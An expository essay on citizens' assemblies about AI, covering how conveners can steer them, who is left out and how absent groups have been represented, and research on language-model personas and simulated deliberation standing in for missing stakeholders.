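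This division is useful, but values and technical facts are harder to separate than it suggests. In Snohomish County, one group of members proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 emergency calls are about heart attacks. A program that never recognises a heart attack is wrong about only 1% of calls, so it would pass either test. Members need some technical help even to state their values in a form that will protect them.

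Snohomish's members proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk and work out how to audit them. This was a reasonable arrangement because the members could say what they cared about and leave the measurements to a board that would continue after the assembly ended.

The witness proposal also makes more sense when its tasks are separated. An assembly could say which dangers should trigger a slowdown, evaluators could run the tests, and the assembly could later judge whether the labs had kept their promises. To do so it would need the labs' own records, which may be hard to get if it depends on a lab for its budget.

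### Who pays and who sets the question

The convener usually pays for an assembly, writes its question and chooses at least the first speakers. If the convener is also the body the assembly might want to restrain, it has many ways to avoid an unwelcome answer without telling anyone what to say.

For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart followed two mini-publics through all their sessions. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, and in 2024 the Belgian foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians about AI. Each group met over three weekends. Petit and Oleart call both "citizenwashing", which means creating an illusion of public involvement with no intention of seriously considering what people say.

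The Commission asked the panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so the panel was not asked whether anyone should develop them. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers played the company's promotional video without presenting a critical view alongside it. Of the 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. When the Commission published its policy on virtual worlds that July, it acknowledged the panel but mostly used the recommendations where they supported its own arguments.

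More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart found that they came largely from universities, consultancies and business, with no critical experts from trade unions or from groups that campaign on data rights or labour. The panel never discussed the hidden work that data labellers do for AI. The organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion, because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. The participants ended with nine broad messages, many about keeping Europe competitive.

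The change of experts is the most serious of these findings because the organisers themselves gave the reason for it. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Petit and Oleart complain that a list of suggested books and films included works by technology executives, but it also included *Black Mirror*, a television series critical of technology. In Belgium, they could follow only the French-speaking groups. The participants might also have wanted a competitive Europe even with a different question and different speakers, which observation can't rule out. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with existing policy proves nothing by itself, but argue that it deserves suspicion when companies have lobbied heavily over that policy.

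The Belgian organisers gave no strict definition of AI at first because they wanted to hear what people thought and felt about it. They meant the result as a message to society as well as to politicians. Such an exercise could be worthwhile, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the public has helped to decide AI policy.

A separate organisation ran both panels, as DemocracyNext recommends. Missions Publiques, a consultancy specialising in citizen participation, organised them with several partners, and had earlier lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology. A firm that hopes to run the next panel has a reason to keep its client happy, even if the client puts no pressure on it.

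Universities can also have an interest in what an assembly proposes. The EPFL AI Center partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture. The members' proposals included long-term funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may simply have agreed that the research was worth funding. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But members can't easily judge what speakers who didn't take part would have added.

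In Snohomish County, by contrast, the county executive kept its own staff out to protect the assembly's independence, and several members complained that they couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for. Councilmember Nate Nehring, who had sponsored the resolution supporting the assembly, would also have liked staff to take part. Letting staff answer questions and then leave the room would probably have done little harm.

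Members also argued with the facilitators over the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, said the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation ran the assembly, replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. From the start, commissioners could let members add to the question and publish whatever they write.

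Stanford responds to worries about its company partners by pointing to outside review of the materials. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions vetted the AI agents forum's briefings for balance and accuracy, and some of them served on the expert panels. James Fishkin, the lab's director, says the process builds trust and leads to better technology. Siu, another convener, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a few people inside each company otherwise make the rules out of public view. This is a fair point, because without company backing there would probably be no forum.

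But balanced briefings can't correct a question that leaves out what the companies would rather not discuss. Asking where users see the most value in AI agents is different from asking whether some agents should be on the market. The forum seems a good way to learn whether people want to approve a payment before an agent makes it, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the companies should be liable when an agent empties somebody's bank account, unless someone other than the companies set the question.

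An assembly can sometimes stay independent of the body that funds it, even if it might restrain that body. Governments pay the judges who rule against them, and this can work because a government can't choose its judge for each case or cut a judge's salary after a ruling. A company could come close to this by giving the assembly's whole budget to a third party in advance, letting the members call their own witnesses, and promising to publish a reply to every recommendation.

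The record so far suggests that companies listen to the public when it suits them. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to find ways of consulting the public on AI, and she says the programme never came close to using the company's reach. In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

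## Who is absent from an assembly, and how people have represented them

Even an assembly with independent funding and a fair question can leave out many of the people its recommendations would affect. How organisers can address this depends on why those people are absent.

| Why they are absent | Example | What could bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| They declined the invitation | A carer who can't give up her weekends | Pay, childcare, different hours |
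| Their group is too small for a lottery to pick reliably | People who are both deaf and blind | Reserved seats or oversampling |
| They are outside the sampling frame | Labellers abroad, undocumented residents, most children | A wider frame or separate meetings |
| They can't attend any assembly | People not yet born, animals | Nothing, so someone else has to speak for them |

People can move between these categories. An undocumented resident is outside the frame if organisers draw names from a population register, but inside it if they post letters to every address. She may then throw the letter away because she fears the authorities will see her reply.

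Deliberate refusal is harder to deal with. Suppose a data labellers' union turns down seats in an assembly on AI at work because the question takes payment per task for granted. The organisers can fill their quotas by giving the seats to other labellers, but the assembly's members may then never learn that the union objected to the question.

In 2017, seven delegates walked out of a convention at Uluru, Australia, about recognising Indigenous people in the constitution. They wanted a treaty and feared that recognition would weaken Aboriginal sovereignty. Replacing them would have restored the number of delegates but hidden the disagreement.

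When a group boycotts an assembly, organisers can at least publish its reasons and let members discuss them, but they shouldn't assume that everyone in the group supports the boycott. A labeller who disagrees with her union and accepts an invitation has as good a claim to a seat as anyone else.

### The claim of everyone affected

To say that someone is missing from an assembly, we need some idea of who should have been there. A vote can't settle this, because we would first have to decide who could vote. Goodin (2007) argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that countries have some reason to give the vote to people who share a territory, since neighbours usually affect one another's interests. But then territory matters only as a rough guide to whose interests a decision affects, and ideally all of those people would have a say in it. A national fishing quota,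 for example, binds only that country's fishermen but affects foreigners who fish the same stock.

A rival principle gives a say only to those whom the law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of it has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle as a supplement. The choice of principle matters a lot for the overseas labellers, because a rule on error checks would bind the firms in the assembly's country but not the labellers, who would do the extra work.

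The all-affected principle is difficult to apply because who is affected depends on what the assembly decides. Suppose an assembly can tell firms to have their current labellers recheck the work, to use software instead, or to send the work to a second contractor in another country. People in that country will get jobs if the assembly chooses the second contractor, but otherwise the decision changes nothing for them. The organisers can't know whether to invite these people until the assembly has decided, and it might decide differently if they were there.

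Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. But somebody also has to choose the options, and a member might propose withdrawing the AI system altogether, which would affect all its users. By this reasoning, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts that this is impossible and suggests that international law could instead compensate outsiders for the effects of other countries' decisions.

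AI systems often affect people in several countries. Workers in one country may label the data, a company in another may train the model, and employers in a third may use it to choose staff. Fung and Gray (2024) recall in *The All-Affected Principle* that the political scientist Robert Dahl had a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in US elections. A Peruvian who uses an American chatbot could make a similar case for having a say in an American assembly on AI.

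Fung and Gray also describe more modest versions of the principle. Influence could depend on how much a person has at stake, so a labeller who may lose her income would have more of it than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for recipes. People could also have influence without a vote, such as through a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to examine the effects on outsiders. These versions suit an assembly that only advises, because it can hear from labellers abroad without first settling whether foreigners should vote. It would need a better answer to that question if its decisions were binding.

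### Ways of bringing people in

Payment and childcare help people who want to come but can't afford to. Snohomish County offered both to the members of its assembly on AI, and may still have lost 11 of the 40. The Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change that met online in 2021, paid each member $600. But Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) report in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that some members could lose their next job if they missed one day of work, and a farmer's crop could be damaged for the whole season. Money is also unlikely to persuade someone who thinks she isn't the right sort of person to take part.

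Oversampling gives a small group more seats than its share of the population, as the organisers of the 2001 Australian deliberative poll did for Aboriginal people. The assembly then no longer mirrors the public. If a group that makes up 2% of the population has 10 of 100 seats, statisticians can correct a survey of the members by giving those ten people's answers a fifth of their usual weight. This doesn't remove the influence of the ten people's arguments on the other members, and they were invited so that the others would hear those arguments.

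Members of a disadvantaged group may also want to meet on their own first. Before the convention at Uluru, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people discussed constitutional recognition at 12 regional meetings. Organisers invited participants instead of drawing them by lot. The meetings helped the convention's delegates work out what they wanted, and they agreed to ask for an Indigenous body that would advise parliament. They still had to persuade other Australians, and about 60% of voters rejected the idea in a 2023 referendum.

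If a group has no seats, witnesses can describe its situation. The Irish assembly on abortion listened to recorded interviews with six women about their experiences and heard from campaign groups on both sides. Recording may have made it easier for the women to speak, but it prevented members from questioning them. Witnesses also have no vote, and they depend on the organisers to invite them. The Belgian panel on AI, for example, never heard about data labelling.

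### Guardians and imaginary future generations

Nobody can interview a river or a person who will be born in 2090. One solution is to appoint a guardian. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and gave it two guardians, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. People who have lived beside the river all their lives can object if the guardians neglect it.

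No one alive today can object in the same way on behalf of people born in 2090, and the present generation can also take power away from any guardian appointed for them. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 the country merged the office into that of a general ombudsman.

Guardians could also speak for living people in other countries. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has proposed a "tribune for non-citizens". In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) expect that a country like Sweden might welcome such a tribune, but that the states that most need one would resist.

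Researchers in Japan have asked ordinary participants to play people from the future, a method they call "future design". They tested it in 2014 on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. The students decided in groups of three, one group after another, and each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. Taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

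In some groups, one student had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that student's pay came out of the present group's money. Of these groups, 60% (21 of 35) took the smaller sum, compared with 28% (7 of 25) of the groups without such a member. The role-players seem to have changed other students' minds, since 54% of the other students in their groups ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28% of students in the groups without a role-player.

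The effect is large, but it is less certain than the number of groups suggests, because the 60 groups belonged to only 12 sequences and each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen. Ten of the 33 role-players whose final opinion the researchers could classify favoured the larger sum, against the interests of the people they were supposed to represent. Those interests were also unusually clear, since the later groups simply wanted more money.

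In *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a real problem. Fifteen employees of the water bureau in Suita, a Japanese city with ageing pipes, discussed the city's water supply in 2050, first as themselves and later as people living in that year. In the second discussion they imagined a different future for the city, proposed different measures and used different criteria to choose between them. But everyone held the discussions in the same order, with a session on past policies in between, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think.

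Role-play seems to work by making people take seriously an interest they already understand. The employees knew that residents in 2050 would need clean water and sound pipes. They would have had much less basis for judging whether people in 2050 would want AI systems to raise their children.

### The Global Assembly's worldwide lottery

Organisers can include living people from other countries by drawing the lottery from the whole world, an approach the Global Assembly tried. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that the organisers picked 100 points on the globe at random, using NASA population density data to make crowded areas more likely to be chosen. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States and one in the UK. Near each point, a local organisation, or "community host", recruited a handful of people. A second draw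 then chose one person per point from the resulting pool of 675, so that the group matched the world's population on sex, age, education and opinion about climate change.

Half of the members were women, and about a third had left school before the age of 12 or had never attended. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, 70% earned $10 a day or less. But the assembly had only 100 seats for almost 8 billion people, or one for about every 79 million. None of the points fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most.

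Local recruitment was less random than the choice of places on the map. Hosts were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from them, such as a friend of a friend, but the evaluators found that some members were the hosts' own friends, colleagues or classmates from a language course. Many hosts could not knock on doors during the pandemic, and one in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. A person who knew somebody at a charity therefore had a better chance of a seat than a neighbour who didn't. Curato and colleagues add that an impersonal lottery may be impossible in a close-knit community where everyone knows the host.

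Members also took part in very different circumstances. Each received $600 for 68 hours of meetings over 11 weeks. For some, this was more than they would normally earn in two months, while others had to spend it on equipment or on a safe place with an internet connection. Some travelled late at night to reach such a place.

Nearly two thirds of the members needed a translator, and several felt that English speakers dominated. Translators sometimes reduced a long story to one sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that a man translating for a woman was giving his own opinions instead of hers.

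The evaluators mainly interviewed disadvantaged members, so these problems may have been less common in the assembly as a whole. Their lead author had also chaired one of its advisory committees, but the team still criticised the assembly.

Anyone who did not get a seat in the Global Assembly could run a community assembly, which the Global Assembly describes as a self-organised event using the same learning materials and a do-it-yourself toolkit. These meetings can reach people whom no lottery would pick, but they favour those with the time and contacts to organise one. The evaluators lacked the resources to study how the meetings went. The Citizens' Track on AI, which supports similar meetings, aims for communities' decisions about AI to take account of everyone affected.

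The 100 members came from 49 countries and territories. When the organisers recruited them, 32 said that climate change was not a global crisis. Yet in the discussions the evaluators analysed, nobody denied climate change, and nobody argued that stopping it would require an end to capitalism or economic growth. The members expressed a narrower range of views than public debate usually contains, and the evaluators suspect that the choice of expert evidence narrowed the discussion.

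### Representing discourses instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose discursive representation, which means choosing speakers by viewpoint so that no important view goes unheard. A discourse, in their sense, is a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In one discourse about AI at work, for example, employers compete and workers have to adapt, while in another, workers can decide together which tools they will accept.

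On this approach, each relevant discourse needs a capable speaker, however few people hold it. Allocating seats in proportion to support could let one view dominate and lead to group polarisation. An issue usually has only a few discourses, so a group of 15 or 20 people can include them all. The method also doesn't require defining the population first, which makes it attractive for problems that cross borders.

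Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest finding the discourses with a technique called Q methodology. Researchers collect several hundred statements about an issue from sources such as newspaper letters, talk radio and discussion groups, and select 35 to 60 that cover the range of opinion. Each participant then sorts the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree".

The researchers compare the results by calculating how closely each pair of people agree. Suppose two people score five statements from 2 to −2, using each score once. The first gives 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and the second gives 1, 2, 0, −2, −1. Their correlation is the sum of the products of their scores divided by 10:

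(2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8.

A correlation of 1 means they agreed exactly, and −1 means they disagreed about everything. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, then groups people with similar rankings and produces a typical ranking for each group, which the researchers interpret as a discourse. A person's "loading" is the correlation between their ranking and the typical one, and people with high loadings are good candidates to speak for that discourse.

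A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses. People who shared the first remained committed to democracy despite its failures, those who shared the second regretted the end of the Soviet Union, and those who shared the third wanted economic development under a disciplined autocracy. A public relations manager had the highest loading on the democratic discourse, 0.70, meaning that his or her views matched it most closely. A student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics both had loadings of 0.60 on the autocratic discourse. An organiser choosing people by age or occupation would have had little reason to group the student with the construction worker.

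A group selected like this can show which arguments exist, but its votes don't measure how many people agree with each one. Selecting a group this way also gives researchers a lot of power, since they choose the statements, interpret the clusters and pick the speakers. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest letting citizens help with the research, checking the description of each discourse with the people who seem to hold it, and asking those people to choose their own speaker.

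But choosing a speaker doesn't make the speaker accountable, and a discourse can't complain if someone misrepresents it. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that speakers must keep talking in terms that make sense within the discourse and justify any change of mind in those terms. For example, an environmentalist who believes nature has value in itself would have to explain why she had started defending a forest for its contribution to tourism. If the debates are public, people who share her original view can hold her to this.

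This answer is reasonable when the people concerned are listening, but a speaker can be faithful to a discourse about a group without being faithful to the group. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of the singer Bono, who has said that he represents Africans who never asked him to. They think his claim makes more sense if he represents a discourse that portrays Africans as victims with little power to help themselves, and that this discourse may be only weakly present in Africa.

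Data labellers could have the same problem. If researchers can persuade 50 labellers to sort the statements, they can also ask those labellers who should speak and send them a recording afterwards. If researchers can't reach any labellers, they must build the discourse from what other people have written about labelling. A human or a language model could then present it. Veri is investigating the use of language models for this, with discourses from real assemblies, in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*. Either kind of speaker might give a consistent and persuasive account of a view that no labeller holds, and nobody in the room would be able to tell.

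## How simulated stakeholders are built and used

A simulated data labeller may be based on only a job title, or on a long interview with a woman who does the work. There is more reason to expect a persona to resemble real people when it draws more on them. But hardly any of the methods let those people decide what the persona says on their behalf.

### From a job title to a recorded interview

The quickest method is to name a group and let the model fill in the rest from its training. *Democratic AI Constitution: Round-Robin Debate and Synthesis*, an online post about drafting rules for AI, takes this approach. Its prompt for liberals tells the model that "your goal is to create content that highlights individual freedoms", along with equal opportunity and social justice. Whoever wrote the prompt decided what liberals care about. For the assembly on AI at work, a prompt of this kind might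 be:

> Speak as a data labeller who works from home for an overseas contractor.

An invented biography adds detail. In a test at an American university, which Fulay and Roy (2025) describe in *The Empty Chair*, a language model wrote the biographies itself, including each character's income, politics and personal history. It then wrote in the character's voice, with instructions not to be too polite. A labeller's version might be:

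> You are Grace, 31. You label street photographs for a contractor that pays per image. Last year it cut your rate without warning. Say what you disagree with in the discussion so far. Do not be overly polite.

Grace is easier to imagine than an unnamed labeller, but the pay cut is no evidence about labellers, because nobody reported it.

Simulated stakeholders can be based on survey answers. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues started with a Dutch survey on climate policy that had more than 12,000 respondents. They turned the answers into numbers and sorted the respondents with K-means, an algorithm that minimises the total squared distance between each person's answers and the average for their group. A language model then wrote a profile of each group, with its attitudes, motives, main arguments and some representative quotations. The profile describes an average that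 may not fit any single respondent. The sorting can also absorb a small minority into a larger group. If 20 of the 12,000 were data labellers, the algorithm would probably put them in with other low-paid people who work from home.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) bases each simulated stakeholder on an interview with a real person. An AI interviewer talked with 90 people in the United States about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should hire locals before foreigners. When a user of the program proposes a policy, a language model reads each transcript and predicts how strongly that person would support it. The user can then click on the person's avatar and hear 60 to 90 seconds of the original recording. The speech is real, but the model picks the clips that support its own prediction. If it wrongly predicts that a woman would oppose a policy, it will look for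 the parts of her interview that make her sound opposed.

A model can also learn from what people have written in earlier debates. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 participants, then had the models write critiques for the other 462. The models worked from the draft statement, the person's opinion and sometimes further details about the person.

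In one debate about a wealth tax, a participant warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax were too severe. The larger of the trained models generated the same argument on the participant's behalf, while an untrained version generated a question about why the tax was needed at all. The participant's critique includes the words "as I said earlier", so the model's input probably already contained the argument, making the task easier than it sounds.

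Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative by its effect on the outcome. On average, participants should agree with the group's final statement just as much when a model writes their critiques as when they write their own. This standard makes sense for testing a mediator, but it doesn't ensure that each person is represented faithfully. The mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques, so a lone dissenter's representative could write almost anything and still pass. Jarrett and colleagues intend the method for simulations and don't recommend it as a substitute for human accountability.

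The last method uses real people's reasoning without trying to copy any one person. Veri, for example, gives models the patterns of argument researchers have observed in members of real assemblies. Maurice Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* sorts survey answers from members of past assemblies into profiles of values and uses those as prompts.

| Basis of the persona | Who supplied the content | Who checked the result |
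|---|---|---|
| A label | The prompt's author and the model | Nobody in the group |
| An invented biography | The model | Nobody in the group |
| Survey clusters | Survey respondents | No check by respondents reported |
| A long interview | The interviewee | Researchers, using the interviewee's earlier answers |
| Past contributions | People in earlier debates | A model that estimated their agreement |
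| An observed discourse | Members of past assemblies | No check by members reported |

Answering a survey or giving an interview does not mean agreeing to be represented by a language model. Jang and colleagues used answers from the South Korean reactor poll, which its organisers had released without names or contact details. This protected respondents' privacy, but it also meant that nobody could ask for their permission and they could not object to personas based on their answers. Organisers who interview labellers could stay in touch with them and send them the persona's statements before presenting these to the assembly.

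### The empty chair

A persona can suggest points for people to consider, speak in their discussion, vote, or take part in a simulation that replaces the discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit* distinguishes between using a model as a tool, where people keep the authority to judge, and treating its contributions as having weight of their own. A persona that only suggests points can remain a tool, but one that votes has weight of its own, because its vote counts even if no one finds it convincing.

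Fulay and Roy tested personas as prompts at a three-day assembly on making the university's campus more sustainable. The 19 student delegates had signed up rather than being drawn by lot, and most already cared a lot about the subject. University staff had no seats. Participants at an earlier student assembly had struggled to play set characters convincingly, so this time Fulay and Roy gave the task to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

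The test took one hour, with the delegates in four groups of four or five. For the first half-hour they drafted questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed what they said. The model then used each group's transcript to generate three characters whose views were missing from it, at least one of whom had little interest in sustainability. Many were local business owners or the university's maintenance workers. The delegates read the biographies aloud, chose a character, read what that character disagreed with and thought they had overlooked, and discussed whether the concern mattered. The facilitator could also have the model write a question in the character's name, which the group could send to the panel or reject.

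Some delegates took the characters seriously. One said that Tony, a character who owned a small business, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to. Two groups recommended questions about the effects on small businesses that closely resembled ones the model had written. The delegates rejected most of the model's other questions.

In a survey afterwards, delegates rated the tool 6.16 on average for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the questions it wrote 5.42, and some found them too general. This may be partly because the model was instructed to keep its questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the character's background.

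The delegates also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability. The average rose from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session, as if 12 of the 19 had each moved up one point. They became a little less likely to agree that people who don't prioritise sustainability are harming society. But the study had no control group, and the delegates had spent much of the day talking to each other, which could have had the same effect. Fulay and Roy say they can't attribute the change to the tool, and suggest comparing the tool with ordinary role-play.

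One delegate worried that the tool could stifle diverse voices by being "a poor substitute" for bringing them in, and wanted it to list missing points without inventing people to make them. Others liked the biographies because they made a concern feel like a real person's problem. A biography can hold a group's attention better than a list, but it also makes it easier to forget that no actual business owner has contributed.

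Fulay and Roy recommend presenting the tool as a way to start a discussion, and advise against treating a persona as an authentic representative of a person or community. They didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters sounded right. The abstract of a later version of *The Empty Chair* reports that participants doubted whether language models could portray different groups accurately, especially already underrepresented ones. The maintenance workers were employed on the same campus, so the organisers of this assembly could have invited one of them for an hour instead.

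### Personas that join the discussion

In the campus assembly, the personas appeared once, after the delegates had talked for half an hour, whereas Xia and colleagues had theirs intervene throughout the discussion. They put 16 master's students into four groups, which discussed two Dutch climate policies in an online chatroom. Each group had two sessions of five rounds, each lasting two and a half minutes, and the chat froze for half a minute after every round while an AI system intervened. In one session, the system identified which of the survey-based personas was missing from the discussion, introduced it, and made its case using evidence from a collection of documents. In the other, the system summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

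The researchers tested whether personas representing missing stakeholders would reduce group polarisation. With the personas, most groups moved away from the side they had initially favoured. With the system designed to find common ground, two of the four groups moved further towards their initial side. Participants said the personas brought in more new arguments and helped them understand other opinions, but they reported no clear difference in empathy or respect.

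Four groups are too few to establish any of this, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive. The comparison also does not show whether the personas made a difference. They supplied opposing arguments backed by evidence, and a plain list of the same arguments might have worked as well. Participants' answers give this explanation some support, because they rated the system's effect on the balance of arguments more highly than its effect on the pressure to agree with the group. Testing it would require a third version of the experiment, with the arguments but no personas.

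Personas can be too agreeable to be useful. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), ethics students discussed problems with AI agents meant to reason from different outlooks, such as care for others or strict moral duties. The students rated the personas similarly and complained that the agents seemed to agree with every opinion. They had wanted more opposition, partly because a counterargument from a machine upset them less than one from a classmate. An assembly that relies on such an agent to represent labellers could conclude that labellers have no serious objections.

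Telling the model to disagree, as Fulay and Roy did, keeps it from agreeing too easily, but a persona that must always find fault will object even to a rule that real labellers would welcome. Members can't tell from the objection alone whether it comes from the labellers' situation or from the prompt.

### Votes cast by software

A persona with a vote can change the result without persuading anyone. In Snohomish County, the proposal about replacing whole departments with AI appears to have failed by a single vote, so one persona could have passed it. It is also unclear how many votes an absent group should have. Organisers can create fifty simulated labellers almost as easily as one, but more copies of the same model don't show that more labellers agree.

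*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that citizens authorise AI agents to vote for them. Each citizen would have an agent trained to reflect their political opinions and ethical views, which would read and vote on every proposed law. A large country could then have direct democracy without asking everyone to study every bill. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and take over whenever they wanted.

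This gives people much more control than a persona does, because an owner can correct or overrule her agent. But the proposal is meant to spare people from reading legislation, and somebody who hasn't read a bill will often not notice that her agent has voted the wrong way. Overseas labellers would gain nothing, since only citizens would have agents. Lavi also accepts that the scheme would threaten the secrecy of the ballot, but thinks people now care less about political privacy and might not need it if power were widely distributed. A labeller whose contractor opposes a new pay rule would still have good reason to keep her vote secret.

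Ravi and colleagues used Agora to study how people write policies to win simulated support. They asked 44 students to write policies that would appeal to the 90 interviewees, and offered $50 bonuses for the most popular ones. Some students could listen to the interview recordings, while the others saw only how predicted support changed as they edited. Both groups ended with average support of about 70–75%, but the students who could listen to the recordings wrote policies that acknowledged opposing views more often (0.59 against 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also reported understanding other people better.

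In interviews, some students without recordings said they had made their wording vaguer to raise the score. One felt like "a data analyst trying to maximize my numbers". Politicians also use vague wording to win votes, but real voters can ask them what they mean. Ravi and colleagues offer Agora as practice for deliberating with people, and the result suggests that this practice works better when users hear reasons as well as seeing a predicted vote.

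*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions and are better suited to informal public life, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account. On this view, a labeller could use a model to understand a bill or write to a minister, but nobody should count the model's output as her vote.

### Simulating the whole assembly

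A simulation can also produce the entire discussion without human members. In 2026 two scholars of deliberation argued for this, mainly to help people deliberate better. Their method uses an ordinary chatbot. The user has the model invent ten participants, asks which perspectives are missing, and has it revise the list. The model then writes small-group discussions in which the characters identify the values at stake, propose policies and weigh their advantages and drawbacks. Finally, each character ranks the options.

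One use of simulated stakeholders is to train facilitators. A trainee could join a simulated argument, see how the characters respond, and try again with a different approach. This seems a sensible place to start, because the characters don't have to represent a particular public and no policy depends on what they say. A trainee would still need practice with people, who interrupt and ramble more than the characters do.

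Another use is consultation in an emergency, when there is no time for an assembly. The scholars imagine a health official in New Zealand who learns of a dangerous new virus. Within minutes, the official could run a simulated debate about travel restrictions and quarantine that included the concerns of Indigenous and homeless people. The official could then send a summary to the communities concerned and ask for comments within the first 72 hours. The communities could correct the simulation and still answer for themselves, but they might spend the little time they have responding to the model's list of concerns instead of raising their own.

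The scholars oppose using simulations to make decisions or to avoid engaging with marginalised communities, and would mix simulated and human participants only where the stakes are low. They also warn that models can reproduce stereotypes, generate false information and produce the answers users want to hear. A simulated discussion doesn't give people the knowledge or confidence they can gain from taking part in a real one. Yet the scholars suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations in place of advisory assemblies. This is in tension with their view that AI should only complement human deliberation, because a council that has bought a cheap simulation may see little reason to pay for a human assembly later.

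Some proposals would require anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the model, the prompts and the number of runs. Without the number of runs, readers can't know whether an official ran the same debate 20 times and published only the one that best supported the policy she already wanted.

### Deliberation at the press of a button

In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike (2023), then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, observes that companies mostly decide for themselves how their AI systems handle countless questions on which informed people disagree, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. A real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, answering a million such questions would cost $200 billion. A language model of the time could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for a dollar.

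Under Leike's plan, researchers would first collect difficult questions about values. They would then hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to help with the facts, and record everything. Each person would also write one or two pages about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views. Next, the researchers would train a model to predict what each person said, given that person's background. The model could then simulate people with many different backgrounds discussing a new question, and a voting rule or a negotiated compromise would turn the discussion into an answer.

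ChatGPT, for example, might have a button for disagreeing with a reply. Pressing it would start a debate in a simulated mini-public about whether the reply was appropriate. The user could read the whole debate or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with the reply, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used to train the system.

One of the voting rules Leike considers is quadratic voting, in which casting *v* votes on a question uses *v*² credits. A person with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question or one vote on each of 100 questions, so a minority could have more influence on what it cares about most. In real elections people might secretly trade votes, but software could stop simulated voters from doing so. However, the strength of feeling would also be simulated, so the credits a simulated labeller spent on a question about pay would depend on the model's prediction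 of how much real labellers care about it.

Leike wants the people who supplied the recordings to rate how well the model expresses their values, which would let them object if it misrepresents them. Most of the other methods don't give people that chance. He also wants researchers to keep comparing simulated decisions with those of real mini-publics, although this is the most expensive test. These checks work only if the backgrounds belong to real people, which limits another advantage he claims for the plan. He says it could include the views of groups so unusual that they have no members, but nobody could confirm that the model had represented those views correctly.

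Leike acknowledges other weaknesses. The few people whose discussions researchers record would influence the results far more than anybody else. Models may reproduce stereotypes or fail to imitate how people change their minds. If a decision turns out badly, there is no person to blame, and engineers can only adjust the system. Most people would not take part and would not understand the technology, which Leike considers a major drawback for the plan's legitimacy. He therefore wants humans to make all important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic institutions.

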